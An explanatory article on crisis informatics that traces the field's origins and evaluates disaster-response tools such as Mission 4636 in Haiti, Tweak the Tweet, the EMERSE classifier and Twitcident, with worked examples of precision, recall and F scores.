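# Crisis informatics and the systems that sort social media in disasters: Twitcident, CrisisTracker and AIDR

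## What crisis informatics is, how it began and how its tools are measured

Crisis informatics is the study of how the public and official bodies create, share and use information through technology in disasters. It draws on computer science, information science and the sociology of disaster, and many of its researchers build software as well as study behaviour. Most of that software analyses social media posts, especially from Twitter (renamed X in 2023). After an earthquake or a flood, people post about collapsed buildings, closed roads and missing relatives, but these posts are mixed in with thousands of prayers, jokes and repeated news items. Tools such as Twitcident, CrisisTracker and AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response) sort the posts so that officials and volunteers can find the ones worth acting on.

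### Who named the field, and what it claims

The name "crisis informatics" comes from Chris Hagar, an information scientist. Hagar (2012), in *Crisis informatics*, dates it to her 2006 conference paper on the design of a course in crisis information management. She describes a field that explores how information, people and technologies connect in crises, including pandemics, terrorist attacks, wars, earthquakes and hurricanes. In her own fieldwork, Hagar, in *Farmers' search for information during the UK foot-and-mouth disease crisis*, examined what a farming community in Cumbria, in north-west England, needed to know during the 2001 outbreak of the livestock disease. She treated the farmers as both providers and seekers of information.

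Leysia Palen's group at the University of Colorado, Boulder, turned the term into a research programme. In *Online Social Media in Crisis Events* (2008), Palen defined the area as one that "examines the technical, social, and information aspects of disasters and crises". A year later, Palen, Vieweg, Liu and other members of the group described the Colorado work as combining sociological research with technology development. Palen and the software engineer Kenneth Anderson gave the field its most quoted definition in *Crisis Informatics* (2016), published in *Science*. They wrote that its central tenet is that people respond to disaster with their own phones and computers "in creative ways to cope with uncertainty". Reuter and Kaufhold, in a later book chapter also titled *Crisis Informatics*, likewise credit Hagar with coining the term and Palen's group with developing it, but they date the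 coinage to 2007.

The argument behind that tenet predates the definition. In *Citizen Communications in Crisis* (2007), Palen and Liu wrote that the public act in disasters "as participants—and not just victims", and that official plans in the United States gave them no role. Since a 2002 statute, the federal government had required a chain of command under a single incident commander, a structure that came from forest firefighting. It suits fires, where crews fight the hazard itself for days or weeks. Many other disasters are brief but are followed by long rescue and relief efforts, and local people do much of that work. Palen and Liu noted that when buildings collapse, local volunteers save most of the people who survive. On September 11, 2001, ferry captains organised themselves to take people off Manhattan.

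In Palen and Liu's account, phones and the web made this behaviour visible and extended its reach, but did not create it. They expected information to travel along new paths: among the people in the disaster, between them and well-wishers far away, and from the public to the authorities, who until then had mostly sent information out and seldom taken it in. They saw that the last path would be difficult, because someone in the official organisation has to receive the photograph of the damage or the location of the person stranded in a flooded attic, check it, and send it to someone who can use it. Palen and Liu guessed that the public information officer, who usually briefs the press, would do this job. They left open how one office could cope with the volume, and the sorting tools are an attempt to solve that problem. Reuter and Kaufhold use a scheme that divides crisis communication by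 sender and recipient, in which such tools serve the flow from citizens to authorities.

### The sociology of panic

All this assumes that people in a disaster behave sensibly enough to be worth listening to. Sociologists had been collecting evidence on that since the 1950s, when, according to Hagar, a University of Chicago project began the first systematic study of human behaviour in disasters. The best-known result concerns panic. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) distinguished panic as extreme, groundless fear from panic as headlong flight, and concluded that such flight is very rare even where one would expect it.

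Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, which is now at the University of Delaware, relied on a few detailed studies. One concerned a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictitious news report of a nuclear accident in the 1970s. Within an hour other media were describing widespread panic, but the panic was a product of the press coverage. The sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, under 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. Other studies, by Norris Johnson, dealt with real danger in a Kentucky nightclub fire in 1977 and a crush at a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979. Clarke (2002) retells both in *panic*. Most of the nightclub guests filed calmly towards the exits, and pushing began only when smoke and flames reached the room. Clarke thinks more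 of them would have lived if they had felt alarmed sooner. In Cincinnati people tried to shield those who had fallen, while the crowd further back kept pressing forward because they couldn't see what was happening.

Clarke admits that nobody has made a full survey of disasters, so there is no statistical proof that panic is rare. He relies instead on the testimony of Quarantelli, who could point to only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. That is a large number of cases, but researchers chose them rather than sampling them. Quarantelli reviewed the question again in *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* and found that most of the old conclusions still held: people do not panic, sit passively or abandon their duties. He was more careful about looting, which he found to be very rare in typical disasters in Western-type societies, while how common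 it is elsewhere is less clear.

Officials who expect panic hold information back, as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did during its accident, and they have little reason to ask frightened people what they can see. If people in danger mostly make reasonable decisions based on what they know, it makes sense to tell them more and to read what they write. What they write may still be false, because a calm and helpful person can pass on a false report as easily as a correct one.

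### From a bulletin board to Twitter

The earliest website of user-written content that Imran, Castillo and colleagues found being used in disaster response appeared after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004 (*Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency*, 2014). It was an electronic bulletin board that its moderators ran for ten days.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, drew far more of this activity, and the chapter *Social Media and Emergency Management* includes it among the first documented cases of social media use in a crisis. Palen and Liu explained the difference by comparing Katrina with the September 11 attacks. In New York, police could cordon off the destroyed area, and relatives of the missing taped thousands of paper fliers to walls and fences at its edge, because anyone with news would pass there. After Katrina there was no such place,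 since evacuees were in shelters across all 48 contiguous states and families had lost touch with one another. People used the web instead, where they annotated maps with damage to particular houses, posted offers of housing and searched for the missing. A month after the storm, a shelter in Baton Rouge had only eight computers for about 1,000 residents. A thorough search for a missing relative could mean visiting hundreds of sites, so the problem of too much information in too many places was present from the start.

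Palen's group studied two more events in 2007. After the shootings at Virginia Tech on April 16, students and strangers compiled lists of the dead on several websites at once. No single list was complete, but together they identified all the victims correctly before the university released any names. In October more than 20 wildfires burned across Southern California for 19 days and destroyed almost 1,500 homes. Residents found the television news too general and often wrong, so they asked each other which roads were closed and where the fire line was. Imran and colleagues count these fires among the earliest known emergencies in which people used Twitter. Twitter played only a small part. Of the 279 people who completed Palen's questionnaire, just under 10 per cent had used Twitter and 4 per cent had broadcast information on it, though most were technically minded people whom the researchers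 had reached through personal contacts and online forums. Palen wanted to learn how people used the technology, and she said that the sample could not show how many did.

By 2009 there were enough tweets to study in bulk. Sarah Vieweg, Palen and their colleagues read tens of thousands of tweets by hand from two disasters that spring, the flooding of the Red River in the northern United States and the fires around Oklahoma City. They were looking for messages that added to *situational awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, where, and what is likely to follow, well enough to act. They found tweets reporting water levels, the position of a fire and the state of a road. Kate Starbird, working on the same flood, found that people near the river wrote more original messages, while distant users mostly passed on the broad outline of the event. Vieweg later extended the reading to four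 crises and distinguished 35 types of information, some about people, some about buildings and infrastructure, and some about the hazard itself. A program needs such categories to sort messages in place of human readers, and after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 it became clear how many messages there could be.

### Two kinds of work, and a warning

Crisis informatics still combines social research with software development. Several of the definitions quoted in *Computational Social Science of Disasters* pair empirical study with the development of technology, and University of Colorado Boulder's *Professors address crisis informatics challenges in 'Science' article* (2016) describes the partnership of Palen and Anderson as one between social science and software engineering. Some researchers interview evacuees or trace how a rumour spread, while others write programs that collect, filter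 and map posts. The two kinds of work depend on each other. For example, a programmer would struggle to decide which reports to look for without knowing how firefighters use them.

*Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards* (Gopal, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 250 studies from 2010 to 2023, most often about floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. Twitter was by far the main source of data, partly because it was the only platform named in the reviewers' search terms. But researchers also preferred Twitter because its posts were easier to collect. Programs collect posts through an interface that the platform provides, called an API. Imran and colleagues reported that in 2014 Twitter let anyone draw a random 1 per cent of all public posts or filter the live stream by keyword. They could find no public equivalent at Facebook, YouTube or the Chinese service Sina Weibo.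 As a result, much of what the field knows about "social media" is knowledge of Twitter.

Palen has also warned against treating all crises as alike because the same platform carries them. Studies of bombings and hurricanes appear side by side, and readers ask whether Twitter or Facebook works better in an emergency before they ask what sort of emergency it is. A storm produces many separate conversations, about flooded streets, power cuts and trains. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the conversation narrowed to who had done it, and users of the discussion site Reddit accused several innocent people. Neighbours who help one another in a flood take work off the emergency services, but in a manhunt the police may want the public to do much less, and a false rumour can put a named person in danger. Differences between crises also affect software, and Imran and colleagues note that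 a program trained on messages from one crisis generally becomes less accurate on another, and even on a later stage of the same one.

### Too many messages, and no single idea of a useful one

The largest burst that Imran and colleagues found on record for a natural hazard was 16,000 tweets a minute, during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which is faster than any office can read. *Participatory mining of data streams beyond crisis mapping* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) describes the task as turning a fast, chaotic stream of texts, photos and videos into "a slowly flowing stream of key updates". Deciding what belongs in the slow stream is the harder part of the problem.

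Which messages are relevant in a disaster depends on who is reading them. Imran and colleagues give three examples. A fire brigade at a wildfire wants to know where people smell smoke, whether they are clearing brush and wetting their yards, and how traffic is moving. A United Nations agency that arrives after a typhoon wants less detailed information, such as which districts have lost electricity and where people have no food or water. For a resident, the most valuable message of the day may be that a sister is safe, which is of no use to anyone else. No general filter for "relevant" tweets could therefore serve all these readers.

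Situational awareness therefore differs from *actionable information*, which is a report specific enough in place, time and need for a given responder to act on it. Gopal and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for data that helps people make prompt decisions, which might include a map of public mood. The stricter definition is hard for a tweet to meet. Imran and colleagues cite a count in which only about 2 per cent of crisis-related messages carried machine-readable coordinates. A place name in the text may be ambiguous, since a fire "in Paris" could be in France or in any of more than a dozen other towns. Thousands of messages reporting that a city is flooded improve the general picture, but a boat crew still needs to know which street to go to.

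The mix also varies from one disaster to the next. Across six crises, the share of tweets that reported damage or other harm ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, and the share about donations from 15 to 70 per cent, so a developer cannot know beforehand how much of each category to expect. Emergency managers, the officials who prepare for disasters and coordinate the response, also worry about staffing. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, pointed out in 2011 that nobody knew how many people an agency would need to monitor several platforms, verify the information and reply to it. Automatic sorting could reduce that number. But Imran and colleagues observed that most of the systems they surveyed started from the data and how to process it, rather than from a need that responders had stated. They thought this might affect whether practitioners adopted the tools.

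### How researchers score a classifier

The usual sorting tool is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each message to a category, such as "asks for help" or "does not". People first read hundreds or thousands of messages and give each one a *label*, the category they judge to be right. From some of these messages, the training set, the program learns which words and other features go with each label. The researchers keep the rest out of training as a test set, and compare the program's choices on them with the human labels. *Clustering* groups similar messages without using labels or setting categories in advance. This saves time at the start of a disaster, but the groups may not match the categories an agency uses in its work.

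A classifier can go wrong in two ways. It can flag a message that is irrelevant, a false alarm, or pass over one that is relevant, a miss. Researchers therefore report two figures. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are truly relevant, and *recall* is the share of truly relevant messages that the classifier flags:

precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms)

recall = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + misses)

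Suppose a flood produces 1,000 tweets and 100 of them ask for help. Classifier A flags 120 tweets, 80 of which ask for help, so it raises 40 false alarms and misses 20 calls for help. Its precision is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80.

Two figures make it awkward to rank systems, so researchers often combine them into an F score. *F1* gives precision and recall equal weight. *F2* gives recall more:

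F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

For classifier A, F1 is 0.73 and F2 is 0.77. Unlike a plain average, both formulas penalize an imbalance between precision and recall. A program that flagged all 1,000 tweets would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Now let classifier B flag more freely. It marks 180 tweets and catches 95 of the 100 calls for help.

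| | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Classifier B | 180 | 95 | 85 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

A scores higher on F1 and B scores higher on F2. An agency can't choose between the programs from either score, because the choice depends on how much harm a miss does and who has to read the false alarms. B gives its reader 60 more tweets than A and finds 15 more calls for help. A rescue service would surely accept the extra reading, but an analyst who only wants a rough idea of which districts are flooded might prefer A's shorter list.

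Accuracy, the share of all messages that a program puts in the right category, is a poor guide here. Classifier A gets 940 of the 1,000 tweets right, an accuracy of 0.94. But a program that never flagged anything would still score 0.90, because 900 of the tweets do not ask for help, and it would miss all 100 that do. The rarer the category, the more accuracy overstates how useful a program is.

Most classifiers give each message a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Another measure, *AUC* ("area under the curve"), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random relevant message scores above a random irrelevant one. The flood example has 100 × 900, or 90,000, such pairs. With an AUC of 0.90 and no ties, the classifier scores the relevant message higher in 81,000 of them, while random scoring would do so in about half. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers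 before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not show how many false alarms a duty officer should expect at the threshold in use.

All these numbers depend on the test set. Recall covers only the calls for help among the messages that somebody collected and labelled, so it leaves out pleas that used none of the search keywords or were never sent. The basic measures also give a correct flag the same credit whether it arrives within a minute or six hours late, and they count the tenth copy of a report as much as the original. In 2013, the organisers of the Temporal Summarization track, a research competition on summarising crisis news, tried to correct this with versions of precision and recall that penalised delay and repetition.

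Comparing systems is harder still. Imran and colleagues found reported accuracies from 0.60 to 0.90 across most of the systems they reviewed. But the developers used different data and baselines, and some reported AUC while others reported F1 or precision, so a system that scores 0.85 in one paper may well be worse than one that scores 0.75 in another.

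## The 2010 Haiti earthquake: sorting messages by hand

On January 12, 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed more than 230,000 people. The country's emergency number stopped working, but 70 to 80 per cent of the mobile phone towers were soon running again and text messages got through. Within 48 hours, a loose group of technologists and aid workers set up a free number, 4636, that anyone in Haiti could text with a report or a plea for help. Most of the messages were in Haitian Creole, which few of the foreign responders could read, so the project, called Mission 4636, relied on people to translate and sort them. No earlier relief effort had tried this on such a scale.

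### From a text message to a point on a map

Munro, a computational linguist at Stanford University who coordinated the translation, printed a few of the messages in *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (2010). One began "Fanmi mwen nan Kafou" ("My family in Carrefour"), gave a street address, and ended "bezwen manje ak dlo" ("needs food and water").

Anyone who texted 4636 got an automatic reply, "message received", in Creole, French and English. The organisers chose words that look alike in all three languages and promise nothing. The text then appeared in a web form, where a volunteer typed a translation and picked a category from a list based on United Nations ones. For the Carrefour message, "food shortage" and "water shortage" would both have been right. Text messages carry no coordinates, so the volunteer also marked the place on a map. It helped to know that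 "Kafou" is Carrefour, on the edge of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Volunteers who did not recognise a place asked in a shared chat room. When one could not find a district called Thomassin, another supplied the coordinates and added that Google's map had no street names there.

The finished report went to responders, chiefly the US military, through a private data feed. A small share of the reports also went to students at Tufts University who were running a public map with software from Ushahidi. Ushahidi (Swahili for "witness") is a Kenyan organisation that first built its mapping tool to record violence after Kenya's 2007 election. The students had started the map within hours of the earthquake, using radio, email and social media. They now picked out the most pressing translated texts, checked the category and coordinates, and published them. If they had chosen the Carrefour message,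 anyone with a web browser could have read it by clicking a point on the map. Lambert and Carlson (2010), in *The Virtual Field*, described the map as a service for both the relief effort and later reconstruction, and said the students planned to hand it over to Haitians by that summer.

Mission 4636 handled about 80,000 messages and produced about 45,000 separate, relevant reports in English from them. The students mapped about 3,000 of these reports. Around 2,000 Creole and French speakers volunteered, most of them Haitians living abroad, and paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over from the sixth week. Munro first estimated the median time from arrival to finished report at under ten minutes, and later analysis lowered the estimate to under five. The students, who spoke no Creole, took more than four hours to locate a message on their own, but their checks improved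 locations that Creole speakers had already marked.

The two groups disagreed about privacy. The translation organisers asked the map's organisers to publish only categories and locations. Ushahidi removed the senders' return numbers but published the texts, including any names and phone numbers that people had typed. Jean-Yves Clémenzo, then a master's student in London, later interviewed fifteen people whose messages were on the map, and only two had heard of it.

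### Who used the map

Early on, Craig Fugate, head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), called the map the most comprehensive and up-to-date available to relief workers. *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* (Meier and Munro, 2010) reported that the Marine Corps was taking information from the Boston team within two days of the number's launch, and that the Coast Guard used the map in its operations. Meier directed crisis mapping at Ushahidi, and both writers were describing their own project. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), whose two writers had also worked on the map, likewise reported that responders soon used the mapped reports.

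The blog post *Macrowikinomics 2* (2010) criticizes the bestseller *Macrowikinomics*, which opens with a text message appearing on a closely watched crisis map on January 17, but the Ushahidi map carried no 4636 messages until January 19. The post points out that the institute had donated to the effort and that hardly anyone had evaluated the effort publicly. It also quotes the view that response teams in Haiti were already overwhelmed, so more information only added to their unread mail.

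Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011), in *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, examined the first two weeks and found little evidence that the public map had contributed to responses to messages sent to 4636. Their study also had weaknesses. They cancelled a trip to Haiti for lack of time and money, so they interviewed nobody who had texted for help. They sent the translators an English questionnaire about mapping software that most of the translators had never used, and they let members of the map project help write the evaluation.

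Nieman Lab's *A year later, lessons for the media from the Haiti earthquake response* (2011) quoted a similar judgement, that only a limited number of responders tried to use crowdsourced information, and not systematically. It appears to come from CDAC Network's *Media, Information Systems and Communities* (2011), which grew out of a meeting that Ushahidi attended, and whose compilers had little reason to play down the map's influence.

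These doubts concern the map more than the messages, since the military could read every translated report in the private feed without looking at the map. Munro wrote in 2010 that, according to the responders, the service had saved hundreds of lives and directed the first aid to tens of thousands of people. Outsiders cannot check those figures, because the military did not publish its records of individual responses. Probably few of the cases were rescues from rubble, since the translation organisers most often saw supplies being delivered to people outside the capital.

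Credit also went to the wrong people. After reports from Grand-Goâve led the Marines to save two people, they thanked the students in Boston, but a graphic designer in Montreal and a writer in France had processed the reports. It is harder to tell why a clinic's request for diesel got a fast response. A volunteer received an email asking her to put the request on the map. An emergency manager then telephoned her to check that it was genuine and passed it to a FEMA adviser. The translation organisers credited the phone calls and treated the map as a place to store the information. But the manager may have learned of the request from the map, and the volunteer's account does not make clear whether that happened.

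### Tweak the Tweet

The volunteers' web form turned free text into separate fields. Kate Starbird and the disaster researcher Jeannie Stamberger wanted people to do that themselves as they wrote. In November 2009, at a weekend event for programmers, they devised a set of hashtags that would let a computer read a tweet as a structured report. Starbird and Stamberger, in *Tweak the Tweet*, illustrated it with an invented wildfire, in which a resident first tweets in his own words and then, after seeing the Red Cross's instructions, in the prescribed form:

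| | Tweet |
|---|---|
| Before | Fire's blocking the street up ahead, my wife and I heading south instead |
| After | #lakewoodfire #road_close #street Cresthill #addy Cresthill & 3rd #comment stay south |

A simple program can read the second version. The first tag identifies the event, the second the type of report, and "#addy" the address. The format also requires the writer to name the street the fire has blocked, which the first tweet left out. But someone near a fire has to learn a small code and type it on a phone, within the 140 characters Twitter then allowed.

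Haiti was the first real trial of Tweak the Tweet. Its main users were volunteers far from Haiti, who found reports that others had posted and rewrote them with the tags. The designers had expected different users, and Starbird (2012), in *Crowdwork, Crisis and Convergence*, calls this activity "Tweak the Tweet translation". She first asked how to teach people to write machine-readable messages, then whom to teach, and settled on the *digital volunteer*, a person who helps a disaster response remotely by finding, sorting or mapping information. Her colleagues promoted the format in hundreds, possibly thousands, of tweets.

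The form made tweets easier for a program to read, but people still had to find and interpret them first. The tweets may also have brought little help. The organisers of Mission 4636 knew of no emergency reported on social media in Haiti that had led to a response, though they recruited most of their volunteers through Facebook and similar sites.

### EMERSE: a classifier for the Haiti messages

Caragea, McNeese and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tried to automate the sorting. *Classifying Text Messages for the Haiti Earthquake* (2011) presented their system, EMERSE (Enhanced Messaging for the Emergency Response Sector), which combined an iPhone app for aid workers, a program that collected tweets, machine translation and a classifier. They tested only the classifier in detail. The Ushahidi map supplied 3,598 messages, and they used the 2,116 that had an English translation.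 People had already labelled these messages with ten categories.

Since one message can ask for both shelter and food, the team trained a separate classifier for each category. The usual method treats a message as an unordered collection of words, here drawn from a vocabulary of 1,525. The team's preferred method merged words that suggested the same categories, which reduced the vocabulary to 165 groups. "Rice" and "formula", for example, both suggest a need for food. The team divided the messages into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

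Caragea, Kim and colleagues, in *Classifying Text Messages for Emergency Response*, give F1 scores for the same messages. These are the scores of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier:

| Category | Single words | Word groups |
|---|---|---|
| Water sanitation | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| People trapped | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Food shortage | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Water shortage | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Hospital or clinic services | 0.56 | 0.59 |
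| News of a person | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Shelter needed | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Collapsed structure | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Medical emergency | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Food distribution | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The researchers call the gain from word groups significant for most categories, but it looks modest compared with the uncertainty they report. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the results with and without word groups overlap in every category except water sanitation. A simple search for each category's most common words often did about as well as the support vector machine.

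The most troubling result is the low score for medical emergencies, where the team's best method reached only 0.31. If precision and recall were both 0.31, the classifier would miss about seven in ten emergencies, and about seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

The labels caused some of the trouble. Mission 4636 intended "food distribution" for reports of agencies handing out food, but its workers often chose it for people who were asking for food. Caragea and colleagues found the same confusion in their data, where a plea for food, water and tents carried that label. A message that asked only for "help" at an address was labeled "water sanitation". High classifier scores also call for caution, because a classifier is scored as correct when it reproduces the assigned label, even if that label is wrong.

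The test was also easier than the real task, because people had already selected and translated these messages. In the full stream of texts, software that looked for actionable messages by their words and short phrases reached an F score of only 0.21. Adding each message's place, time, topic and source raised the score to 0.86, which suggests that much of a message's urgency depends on context rather than wording.

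EMERSE does not seem to have reached responders. Caragea and colleagues illustrated its use with invented scenarios, including one in which it prevents an epidemic. Fourteen months after they published, Meier summarised the work in a blog post, *Enhanced Messaging for the Emergency Response Sector (EMERSE)*, and was still waiting for news of the project.

### The work left for software

At their busiest the volunteers handled about 10,000 messages a day, roughly one for every 1,000 people in Haiti. The largest phone company offered to advertise 4636 on every customer's phone, but the organisers declined because they could not have kept up with the replies. But then the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that was texting public advice to Haitians, began sending it from 4636, and people replied. Meier and Munro estimate that these replies outnumbered genuine reports by at least ten to one.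 On the first day the replies delayed messages by hours, and the translators took three days to discover the cause.

Workers also wasted effort on duplicates, because some people sent the same text several times and different workers processed each copy. Software can match copies quickly, but it should not simply delete them because, as Caragea and colleagues point out, a report is more likely to be true when many people make it independently. CrisisTracker, which volunteers later used during the Syrian civil war, groups similar reports partly for this reason.

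Volunteers also tired. The third week brought the most messages, yet the Boston team's output that week was 80 per cent below the week before, as term began and the television crews moved on. Every translator still doing large amounts of work after the fourth week had been there since the first. One helper who had lost nobody in the earthquake slept badly and felt depressed for weeks. Paying workers in Haiti about 50 cents a message gave the project a steadier workforce, but took weeks to arrange.

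Location would be the hardest part to automate. Senders used local names, such as "Okap" for the city of Cap-Haïtien, and described places that weren't labelled on any online map. A program would need the knowledge that Haitians had supplied in the chat room. Even with coordinates, responders wanted confirmation from a person and tried to call senders back.

When the volunteers fell behind and began to skip messages that looked useless, Coast Guard officers also asked them to stop filtering and translate everything. The officers wanted to judge relevance for themselves, which they could do only once the text was in English.

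## Twitcident: filtering tweets for Dutch emergency services

Unlike the people who texted 4636 in Haiti, most people who tweet about a fire are writing to their friends, not to someone who might help, so a fire service that wants their reports has to find them among all other tweets. Twitcident, a Dutch system, automated that search. Richard Stronkman began it in 2011 as a master's project at Delft University of Technology, which continued developing it with his company, CrowdSense, and TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research.

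### From a pager message to a search

On January 5, 2011, fire broke out at Chemie-Pack, a chemical company in the Dutch town of Moerdijk. Abel, Hauff and colleagues (2012) used this fire to show how Twitcident worked. Dutch emergency services announce incidents over P2000, a paging network whose messages the public can read. The Moerdijk message contained a priority level, the word "fire", a street and postcode, the town and the company's name. Twitcident turned it into a search for tweets posted since that day that contained "Moerdijk" or "Chemie-Pack" and also a word such as "fire", "smoke" or "flame".

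Twitter had one API for past tweets and another for new ones as they appeared. Twitcident used both, so it could also retrieve what people near the fire had written before the emergency services announced anything.

A search for "Moerdijk" would miss someone in the city of Dordrecht who wrote about toxic smoke. As tweets came in, the program therefore built up an *incident profile*, a list of the incident's characteristics with a weight for the importance of each. Abel and colleagues printed the start of the Moerdijk profile:

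| Attribute | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| location | Moerdijk | 1.0 |
| location | Dordrecht | 0.73 |
| type | fire | 1.0 |

The program then used the profile to broaden the search, adding Dordrecht, the word "toxic" and the hashtag #moerdijkFire. A search expanded with terms from its own results can drift off topic. If a popular joke about the fire mentions a singer, the singer's name enters the profile, and the next search brings in tweets about concerts. To limit this drift, Twitcident blended each new profile with the original one from the pager message.

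### Names, rules and filters

To compare a tweet with the profile, Twitcident had to turn the tweet into the same kind of list. Four outside services picked out the names of places, people and organisations, a task called named entity recognition. Twitcident matched these names to entries in DBpedia, a database made from Wikipedia, so that it would treat "Austin" in a tweet about a Texas wildfire as a location rather than a man's name. The four services worked only in English, so Dutch tweets went through machine translation first, and a mistranslated place name could cause errors in every later step. Twitcident also extracted names from the pages linked in a tweet.

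Hand-written rules then marked tweets that reported casualties, damage or risks. Other rules marked tweets whose writers were seeing, hearing, feeling or smelling something. Someone who smells smoke is probably closer to the fire than someone who repeats a headline. Twitcident used the locations of these first-hand tweets to map the area an incident affected.

Abel and colleagues built two filters to decide which tweets belonged to an incident. The keyword filter turned the profile into a list of search words and scored each tweet by its wording. Regardless of score, it removed all tweets shorter than 100 characters and any with a letter repeated three or more times in a row, as in "oooooooooh".

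The semantic filter ignored the wording and compared the two lists of attribute-value pairs. It used *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of pairs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

Jaccard similarity = pairs in both ÷ pairs in either

Here are three invented tweets, compared with the three pairs of the Moerdijk profile:

| Tweet | Pairs in the tweet | In both | In either | Similarity |
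|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge fire in Moerdijk, smoke over Rotterdam | fire, Moerdijk, Rotterdam | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Fire in Moerdijk, smoke over Rotterdam, Barendrecht and Zwijndrecht | fire, Moerdijk, Rotterdam, Barendrecht, Zwijndrecht | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Lovely evening in Dordrecht | Dordrecht | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The tweet that names three towns under the smoke is the most useful of the three, yet it scores no higher than the one about a lovely evening. Every new fact in a tweet adds to the list of pairs "in either" and lowers the score. The weights reduce this effect a little. Abel and colleagues do not state how they included them, but in the usual weighted version of the formula the three tweets score 0.54, 0.35 and 0.27. Updating the profile also helps, because once enough people have mentioned Rotterdam, it joins the profile and raises a tweet's score. Until then, the filter favours tweets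 that repeat what is already in the profile.

Twitcident's users made the final selection themselves through *faceted search*. The screen listed the pairs found in the remaining tweets, and users could click on several, such as "Dordrecht" and "smelling something", to see only the tweets that contained them all. The charts and maps changed to match. Users could sort the results by time or by estimated relevance, which depended partly on who had written the tweet.

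### A test on general tweets

Abel and colleagues tested the filters on about 16 million tweets from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of competitions for search software. The collection came with 50 topics and human judgements of which tweets were relevant to each. The main measure was *mean average precision*, which is higher when a program places relevant tweets nearer the top of its list. Precision at a given position is the share of tweets up to and including that position that are relevant. For each topic, the precisions at the positions of the relevant tweets are averaged. If a topic has two relevant tweets and the program ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1 ÷ 1 and 2 ÷ 4, and the average is 0.75. The program's score is the mean of these averages over all the topics.

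The semantic filter scored more than twice as high as the keyword filter on this measure and on precision in the first 10 and first 30 results. It also raised recall by 41.8 per cent. Faceted search placed the first relevant tweet significantly higher in the results than ordinary keyword search did.

These are large gains, but the TREC collection was made for general search, not for disasters. Its topics came with no pager messages, so the test did not cover the step from a P2000 message to a search, and it could not show whether the filters would find a report of a trapped person. The comparison may also have overstated the semantic filter's advantage. If the keyword filter ran as Abel and colleagues describe it, it discarded every short tweet, and part of the semantic filter's gain in recall may come simply from keeping them.

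### The Pukkelpop storm

In *Towards a realtime Twitter analysis during crises for operational crisis management*, Terpstra, de Vries and colleagues (2012), including Stronkman, used Twitcident to examine tweets from a real disaster after it had happened. At 6:15 p.m. on August 18, 2011, a storm struck the Pukkelpop music festival near Hasselt, Belgium, which had 60,000 visitors. Many ran into the tents, and one tent, the Chateau, collapsed. Five people died, ten were seriously injured and more than 100 had minor injuries. The researchers collected 156,157 tweets from two days and analysed the 96,957 posted between noon and midnight on the day of the storm. Posting peaked at 576 tweets a minute shortly after 9 p.m.

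P2000 covers only the Netherlands, so Twitcident did not detect this incident and the researchers wrote the search by hand. They included names for the festival, such as "pukkelpop" and "pp11", and hashtags that did not exist when the storm struck. The most popular of these was #hasselthelpt ("Hasselt helps"), which a local man introduced about two hours later to connect stranded festivalgoers with residents who could offer a bed, a meal or a shower. It appeared in 9,315 tweets. Some of them, including an offer of a place to sleep, mentioned neither the festival nor the storm. An operator working live would have missed such offers until someone noticed the new hashtag. The incident profile was supposed to pick up new terms automatically, but the researchers could not test this with a search written in hindsight.

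Terpstra and colleagues looked for early warnings of the storm in tweets sent before 6:15 p.m. The number of tweets rose about half an hour before the storm because people were retweeting a joke by Shannon Leto, one of the musicians, that it "might be a wet one out there". It accounted for 277 of the 311 retweets in the next 37 minutes. The real warnings were too few to show up on the graph. The researchers read all 343 original tweets from the last 90 minutes and found 22 whose writers feared that the storm would hit the festival, mostly people in places it had already reached. Fifteen of the 22 combined a weather word such as "hail" with an emotional one such as "heavy" or "oh no". A program could search for that combination, but the researchers did not count how many false alarms it would raise on an ordinary rainy day. They had also collected only tweets containing a festival term, so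 they missed anyone upwind who described the storm without mentioning the festival.

The clearest result is that festivalgoers tweeted about damage some 40 minutes before the website of the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported it. At 7:01 p.m., the website said that the festival had stopped and that a tent had possibly collapsed. One festivalgoer had posted a photograph of the collapsed tent 17 minutes after the storm began.

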